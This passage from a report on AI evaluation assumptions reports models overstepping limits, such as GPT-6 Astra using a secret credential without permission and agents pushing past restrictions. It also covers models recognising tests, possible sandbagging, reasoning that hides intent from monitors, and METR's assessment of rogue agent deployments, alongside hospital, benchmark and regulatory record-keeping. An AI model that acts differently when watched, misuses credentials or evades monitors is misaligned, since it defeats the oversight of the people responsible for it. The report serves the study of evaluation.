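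Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave each conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether the conversation was a test. They also used monitors to search the original written reasoning for statements about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

| Source of the conversation | Flagged as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
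|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognise, often from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the live conversations that the model flagged, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

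The close match between live and replayed traffic is good evidence that replaying a conversation does not in itself make the test detectable. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the older model's style might help the new model detect the test.

An independent study, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), found traces of this kind by asking 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

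Whether a real conversation looked like a test also depended on which model had written it. Every judge rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. When Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had another model regenerate them, the original model's identity still explained 8% to 11%. Replacing only the last reply, as OpenAI does, therefore leaves signs of the old model. These signs can make a conversation look more like real use as well as less, so the new model will not necessarily take them as signs of a test.

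Asking a model directly whether a prompt is a test shows whether it can recognise one, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Its written reasoning may not show this either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. A model's internal activity may therefore reflect the difference even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

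Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the common worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. For example, a model that misreads a safety test as a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

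An evaluator who finds signs of awareness therefore cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for testing.

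### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Companies seldom let outsiders see their users' conversations, so independent evaluators need another source of real conversations. One is WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private traffic. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use, although the original conversations were more than a year older than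 the model.

Williams and colleagues found that, for the three releases in the main study, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than chance, but too unreliable for an evaluator to choose between two similar models on one kind of misbehaviour.

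Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the final reply often contains no sign of the doubt.

WildChat was much less useful for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. This seems inconsistent with their average of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. A large difference is still plausible, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and few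 people were using chatbots as agents in 2023.

The researchers also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary conversations may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as making things up. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have rated OpenAI's models too highly. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

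An outside evaluator can copy this procedure but cannot check the result, because only the developer has the real rates. The evidence that WildChat works comes entirely from OpenAI's models, and WildChat itself consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may be a worse guide to how people use another company's product.

### Will the next users resemble the last ones?

Replaying conversations assumes that people will keep asking roughly what they asked recently, which is a smaller assumption than one about what they might ask. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new system prompts. Williams and colleagues now think using only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

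The sample also excludes business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A forecast from the remaining conversations is weak evidence about how a model will behave for, say, a law firm that uploads contracts.

A new feature could change use more abruptly. If a chatbot gains the ability to send emails, last month's conversations will contain few requests to send one. The GPT-5 releases were not a test of this, because they were similar products a few months apart.

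### Do the earlier turns suit the new model?

If a new model had answered the first question better, the user might never have asked the second. Mukundan and colleagues' objection to replaying old conversations applies to OpenAI's method, which generates only one new reply and so cannot show how a user would respond to it. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

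They compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies to its own, and the results never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. That difference includes both changes in what users wanted and the effect of the old model's turns, so neither seems to have been large in that case, although the two could have partly cancelled out. A model that differed more from its predecessor could produce a larger error.

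### Do simulated tools respond like real ones?

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because an unreleased model with access to real systems could damage them. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. For a test on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, the company gave the simulator the original record of each task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

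A judge model, GPT-5.4, then saw the real run and the simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The runs simulated with all of the help therefore looked realistic to GPT-5.4, but a more capable model working inside the simulation might notice more.

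The results for GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring. In September 2026 OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative than the comparison with the original traffic, which several models had produced. But Sol and Astra differed on the same tasks, which suggests that a simulator good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.

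In the main safety result, Astra took seriously misaligned actions, such as using a secret credential without permission, in 34 of the tasks, and Sol did so in 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still took about 57% fewer such actions than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, but the models may have been aware without writing it down. The replay also covers only the final turn of each task, so it could miss failures that develop over a long run.

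### Do the graders count correctly?

Checking a forecast after release does not test the grader. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will miss them in both the replayed conversations and the real ones, so the forecast could look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. Finding this error would require a separate check, such as having people read a sample of conversations. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

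Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to judge whether it intended to deceive. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. A forecast of less deception in a later model could therefore mean that the model will deceive people less, or only that its reasoning will mention deception less often.

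### Are rare disasters in the sample?

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably be missing from a sample of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that only a new tool or ability makes possible, so OpenAI still uses red-team tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) listed Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

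## Writing down and monitoring the conditions of a result

A developer that replays last month's conversations assumes that next month's will be similar. Other people can account for that assumption only if someone writes it down, attaches it to the forecasts that depend on it, and keeps checking whether it is true. The same applies to an assumption that an evaluator finds in a line of code or a failed test.

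### A record for one assumption

The invented hospital program described earlier prepares data for a model that warns staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. The program drops every patient without a recorded age from the data. The note "assumes ages are not missing" would be accurate, but ward staff could not tell from it what to do. A fuller record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
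|---|---|
| Assumption | At most 2.4% of patients have no recorded age when the model runs |
| Source | A line in the preparation program, which its author has confirmed |
| Result that depends on it | "At least 80% of patients who deteriorate get a warning" |
| How it is checked | A program counts missing ages over the past three months |
| Who checks it | The ward's data engineer, who reports to the deputy medical director |
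| What happens if it fails | The hospital withdraws the 80% claim and retests the model |

The 2.4% limit follows from the 80% claim. Suppose the model gives a warning for 90% of the deteriorating patients whose age it knows, and gives no score to anyone else. As in the earlier example, 4% of patients with a recorded age deteriorate, and 20% of those without one. If a share m of patients have no recorded age, the share of deteriorating patients who get a warning is

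0.9 × 0.04(1 − m) / [0.04(1 − m) + 0.2m]

This is about 82% when m is 2%, as in the hospital's old records. It falls to 80% when m reaches about 2.4%, and to 71% when m is 5%. A hospital that claimed only 75% could let m rise to about 3.8%.

The period over which the share is measured also matters. If the hospital admits 500 patients a week, 2.4% is 12 patients. Even if the true share stayed at 2%, the count would exceed 12 by chance in about one week in five, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. Over three months, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. Individual patients can't wait three months, so the hospital also needs a rule for them, such as having a nurse use a paper chart to assess anyone without a recorded age.

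It helps to fill in the last row before anything goes wrong, because people who rely on the model will have reasons to call a failure minor or out of scope once it has happened.

### Machine-readable descriptors

Lewis and colleagues collected their examples of mismatches between teams as the first step towards machine-readable descriptors. These are files that list the attributes of each part of a system in a fixed format, so that a program can compare them.

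For example, a descriptor for the hospital's model could list its requirements as 8 gigabytes of memory and values of CRP, the blood protein, in milligrams per litre. Another descriptor, for the laboratory's data, could record that CRP is supplied in milligrams per decilitre. A program could then report the conflict before the model scored any patients. Lewis and colleagues want such checks both while engineers are designing a system and while it is running. They hope to catch problems such as computers that are too small for the model, data in use that differ from the training data, and monitoring tools that don't track the accuracy measure chosen for the model.

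Descriptors could also serve readers who want different information. In the researchers' survey, data scientists considered evaluation results the most important information to share about a trained model. Software engineers gave equal priority to test cases, the decisions and assumptions behind the model, and guidance on interpreting its output. Operations staff and managers considered the computer configuration among the most important items.

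A program can compare units or memory sizes, but somebody has to turn "asthma lowers the risk of death" and a hospital's treatment policy into attributes before it can compare them. The 2021 paper covers the interviews and the survey but leaves the descriptors to a later phase, so it has no evidence that they prevent mismatches.

### BenchmarkCards and staged testing

Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, which describe a test instead of a system. The benchmark's designers fill in half of the card once, without having to guess who will use the benchmark. Anyone considering a particular deployment then fills in the other half. A shortened card for the medical chatbot benchmark looks like this:

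| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Three experienced doctors, with four others reviewing | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, since patients may omit or misreport things |
| Is there a conversation? | No, only single messages | No, patients and chatbot exchange several |
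| Does the model make the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient does |
| What outcome does the test measure? | How often the model picks the right diagnosis or treatment | No, the real outcome also depends on what the patient does |

The first three questions concern task assumptions, which conversation data can test, and the last two concern outcome assumptions. Raman and colleagues build a staged evaluation on this distinction:

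1. Run the benchmark and compare its card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations or other data on the task assumptions.
3. Measure how much performance falls when each task assumption is dropped, and improve the model where the fall is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance and by how much evidence already exists.
5. Run studies with people to test the most important ones.

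Another study they describe shows why the last step matters. Health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria preferred notes written with a language model's help, but the model did not make them better at choosing which patients to test. A benchmark based on the workers' opinions would not have shown this, no matter how many opinions were collected.

Raman and colleagues argue that testing task assumptions is practical because it takes only a few samples from the planned deployment. A few samples are enough to reveal large differences, such as patients writing much shorter messages than doctors. But if 5% of real messages are of a kind that the benchmark lacks, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

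They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the cards. They filled in the example after the trial had shown which assumptions failed, which is much easier than filling it in beforehand. A harder test would be to give the designers' half to hospital staff before a trial and see whether they identify the assumptions that later cause problems.

### Operational design domains and safety cases

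An operational design domain records assumptions as limits on use, such as daytime driving on freeways. The format suits conditions like weather and speed, which a driver or sensor can observe. A safety result can also depend on how people labelled the training images and whether test data leaked into training, but the domain usually leaves these out.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include all of these assumptions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes how to build one for a machine learning component. The method has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

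The top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. Developers have to describe that environment, including the people in it. Developers of a cancer screening model, for example, have to say how closely an independent clinician examines its output. Hawkins and colleagues also mention that models predicting deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19 are sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity.

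The top claim in the AMLAS argument comes with an explicit assumption, labelled A1.1, that the allocated requirements are correctly defined. AMLAS leaves the justification for this assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

An example that Hawkins and colleagues offer only as an illustration shows how much can depend on A1.1. A car's detector has to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A detector could meet this requirement, and the argument would still contain no evidence about someone crossing elsewhere, like the woman in Tempe. But a reader who sees A1.1 at least knows to ask who chose the requirements and which pedestrians they considered.

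| Form | Who fills it in | How it records assumptions | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | Each team, for its own part | As attributes that a program can compare | Anything hard to express as an attribute |
| BenchmarkCard | The designers, then each user | As answers about the test and the planned use | How developers trained the model |
| Operational design domain | The system's maker | As limits on the conditions of use | Data collection and labelling |
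| AMLAS safety case | The developers and safety engineers | Beside the claim that depends on them | Errors in the requirements it starts from |

AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. According to AMLAS, parts of it should also help with reinforcement learning. But a language model agent whose tools change would need a much longer description of its environment.

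### METR's table of assurances

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is a working example of an assumption record for a language model. METR listed five key assumptions behind its conclusion that the model posed little risk, and put OpenAI's assertions beside them. In shortened form:

| Assumption | OpenAI's assertion |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no direct training pressure had taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
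| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training computation, and there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the core results, and OpenAI had shared any methods or tools known to improve performance drastically |
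| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical work |
| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper limit on future time horizons were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR said that it had not independently verified these assertions and assumed they were true. It sent OpenAI its questions on 5 November, received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November, and shared a draft of its report four days later.

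METR had some evidence of its own about the first assumption. It examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. An automatic monitor flagged seven runs, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. But this evidence depends partly on the assertion it was meant to check, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning might also have produced transcripts with no such sign. Such an assertion can be wrong even when a company is honest. For example, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of a later model.

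The last row is the hardest for an outsider to assess. METR's projection assumed that OpenAI might have used equally capable models internally for up to 60 days before the release. METR chose that number before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The confidential information later made METR more confident in its 20-hour limit, but readers can't tell whether 60 days was much longer than necessary or barely long enough.

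The table still improves on a plain statement that the risk is low, because readers can see from it which facts would undermine the conclusion. But unlike the hospital's record, it doesn't list who will keep checking the assertions or what METR would do if one turned out to be false.

### What changed in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

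Assessing a company makes sense for assumptions about monitoring and internal use, because these don't begin or end with a product release. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another round from August to October 2026.

The companies also had less control over what METR published in the 2026 exercise than OpenAI had over the 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had the right to review and approve. In 2026, companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed, but had no right to approve the industry-wide report.

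The companies still had considerable influence. Any company could leave the pilot without public disclosure at any time before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

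The exercise produced a questionnaire that others could reuse. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave updated answers on key claims from the questionnaire. Reusing the same questions makes it easier to see which answers have changed, although this evaluation again required OpenAI's approval.

Outside review can also lead a developer to revise its risk argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, publishing both its original review and an updated one. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinion.

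By November, METR had a clearer way to mark what readers could not see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on it.

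### Watching assumptions while the system runs

A written assumption can become false the day after someone approves it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose choosing assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs. If A stands for those assumptions, the aim is the same relation as for the automatic brake, with A in place of D:

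A, S ⊨ R

As long as the system can confirm A, there is reason to expect the requirement, R, to hold. When A fails, the system can warn its operator or switch to something safer. If a person is in charge, A should also be easy to explain, so that they understand why the system may no longer be able to meet R.

Ideally, A would be the weakest assumption that guarantees R, but that assumption may be impossible to monitor. For example, the automatic brake requires every pedestrian in the road to be visible to the camera. It can't check this directly, because a road with a pedestrian the camera can't see looks the same to it as an empty road.

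A designer might instead require that the camera can see lane markings 60 metres ahead. This would disable the brake on some clear roads where the paint has worn away. The requirement would also need testing, because a child in dark clothing may be harder to see than white paint. Seshia and colleagues report that engineers can extract assumptions suitable for monitoring in simple cases, but say that making this practical needs more research.

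They also recommend combining checks made during design with checks and recovery at run time. One approach, Simplex, pairs a complicated, error-prone module with a formally verified backup. The backup might be the nurse's paper chart for the hospital, and a lower speed limit for the brake.

Stopping a system is safe only if its backup is available in time and works well enough. Uber's car relied on an operator who was looking at her phone, and the Thai eye-screening system handled doubtful results by sending patients to a specialist on another day. A language model agent halfway through changing a database may need to finish or undo the change before it stops.

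### What a monitor can and cannot observe

The hospital could monitor some of its assumptions almost immediately, others only after a delay, and one not at all.

| Condition | What the hospital can watch | When it would know |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a recorded age | The age field | Before each score |
| The installed model is the one that was tested | A digital fingerprint of the model file | Whenever the program starts |
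| CRP arrives in the expected unit | The average reading, compared with earlier weeks | Within days |
| Staff respond to warnings | Who opened a warning and what they did next | Within hours, though not why they did it |
| Patients with the same readings deteriorate as often as before | Later deaths and transfers to intensive care | After weeks |
| A treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment | Nothing directly | Never for that patient |

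The warnings themselves complicate the last two rows. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the records show a patient with a high score who did not deteriorate, so the model may look less accurate because its warning helped. Hiding the scores from staff for a while, as researchers did when they tested the second Epic sepsis model, would avoid this problem, but staff could not act on correct warnings during that time.

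A developer can record a language model's version, system prompt, permissions and network access for every run. Before a test, a program can try to reach the internet and cancel the test if it connects. A developer can also track the proportions of different kinds of requests. It is much harder to observe whether a model would behave differently if it did not suspect it was being tested, or whether users who received bad advice acted on it.

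Some conditions can be checked only from inside the company. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are just learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A record can still list such a condition, but it should state that nobody is checking it, so that readers don't take a lack of alarms as evidence that the condition holds.

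### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. It requires developers to formulate their assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. For the pneumonia records, a developer would have had to state whether "survived" meant that the illness was mild or that the patient had lived after hospital treatment. The article also covers data collection and preparation, possible biases, and gaps in the data.

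Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, they have to explain their key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom they intend the system to be used. They also have to describe their testing procedures and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

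The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product laws. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well companies will comply.

The Act requires developers to state assumptions, but Article 10 does not prescribe a format that links each one to a test result, a check and a response. A company could presumably write "the data represent the intended population", which gives readers little to test. The full technical documentation goes to authorities and assessment bodies, not to the general public, so independent researchers may not be able to see the assumptions recorded there.

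### Will the records become paperwork?

Sceptics may reasonably object that a company will fill in whatever form a regulator or customer demands and then carry on as before. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger, that an accurate report can mislead readers who use it to answer a question it was never meant to answer.

Their main example is California's disengagement reports. Under the state's earlier rules, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. The state did not intend the reports as a ranking. Suppose one company reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet freeways and another reports 40 in the same distance on crowded city streets. Even if both reports were complete and correct, they would not show which system is safer.

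Federal crash reports help regulators notice incidents, but they don't include the number of miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo, a self-driving car company, included the mileage and compared the cars with human drivers. The comparison still depends on choosing human drivers who used similar roads in similar conditions.

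Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which starts with the claim and then states the evidence it needs:

- the ability in question, and why the measured event represents it
- the number of miles, users or other opportunities for that event to occur
- the conditions to which the claim applies
- how people recorded and classified the events
- who had access to the data and chose the comparison

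Companies need to plan this monitoring before deployment, because they may not be able to recover missing information later. If the hospital's program never logs the patients it does not score, nobody can work out how many there were.

The paper argues from the design of these reporting systems. It doesn't measure how often people misread the data, and its contract is untested. It still gives a good reason to include the "result that depends on it" field, because readers who want to use a number for another claim can see that nobody has checked the assumptions behind that claim.

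Maintenance is probably the more serious problem. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers acknowledged that the inputs models receive, and what people consider safe, can change after a benchmark's publication. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs. Yet only one regularly updated his benchmark, and the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

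They blamed the cost and a lack of incentives. One had meant to keep improving his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another needed new mental health data, which were hard to obtain. The participants from industry said their own safety evaluations used red-team tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Those internal evaluations changed constantly, presumably because someone needed the results to make decisions.

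Interviews with five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common neglect is, but they suggest that awareness of an assumption is not enough to make anyone maintain it. They also weaken one of Raman and colleagues' replies to the objection that testing assumptions takes too much work. The reply is that the work comes mostly at the start. Checking once may take little work, but an assumption about users or patients needs checking for as long as people rely on the result.

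Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect feedback on how people use benchmarks, and that researchers and companies agree on when to update or retire one. The developer who did update his benchmark estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The hospital could add an expiry date to its record, so that the 80% claim lapses after a year unless the data engineer has rechecked the assumption.
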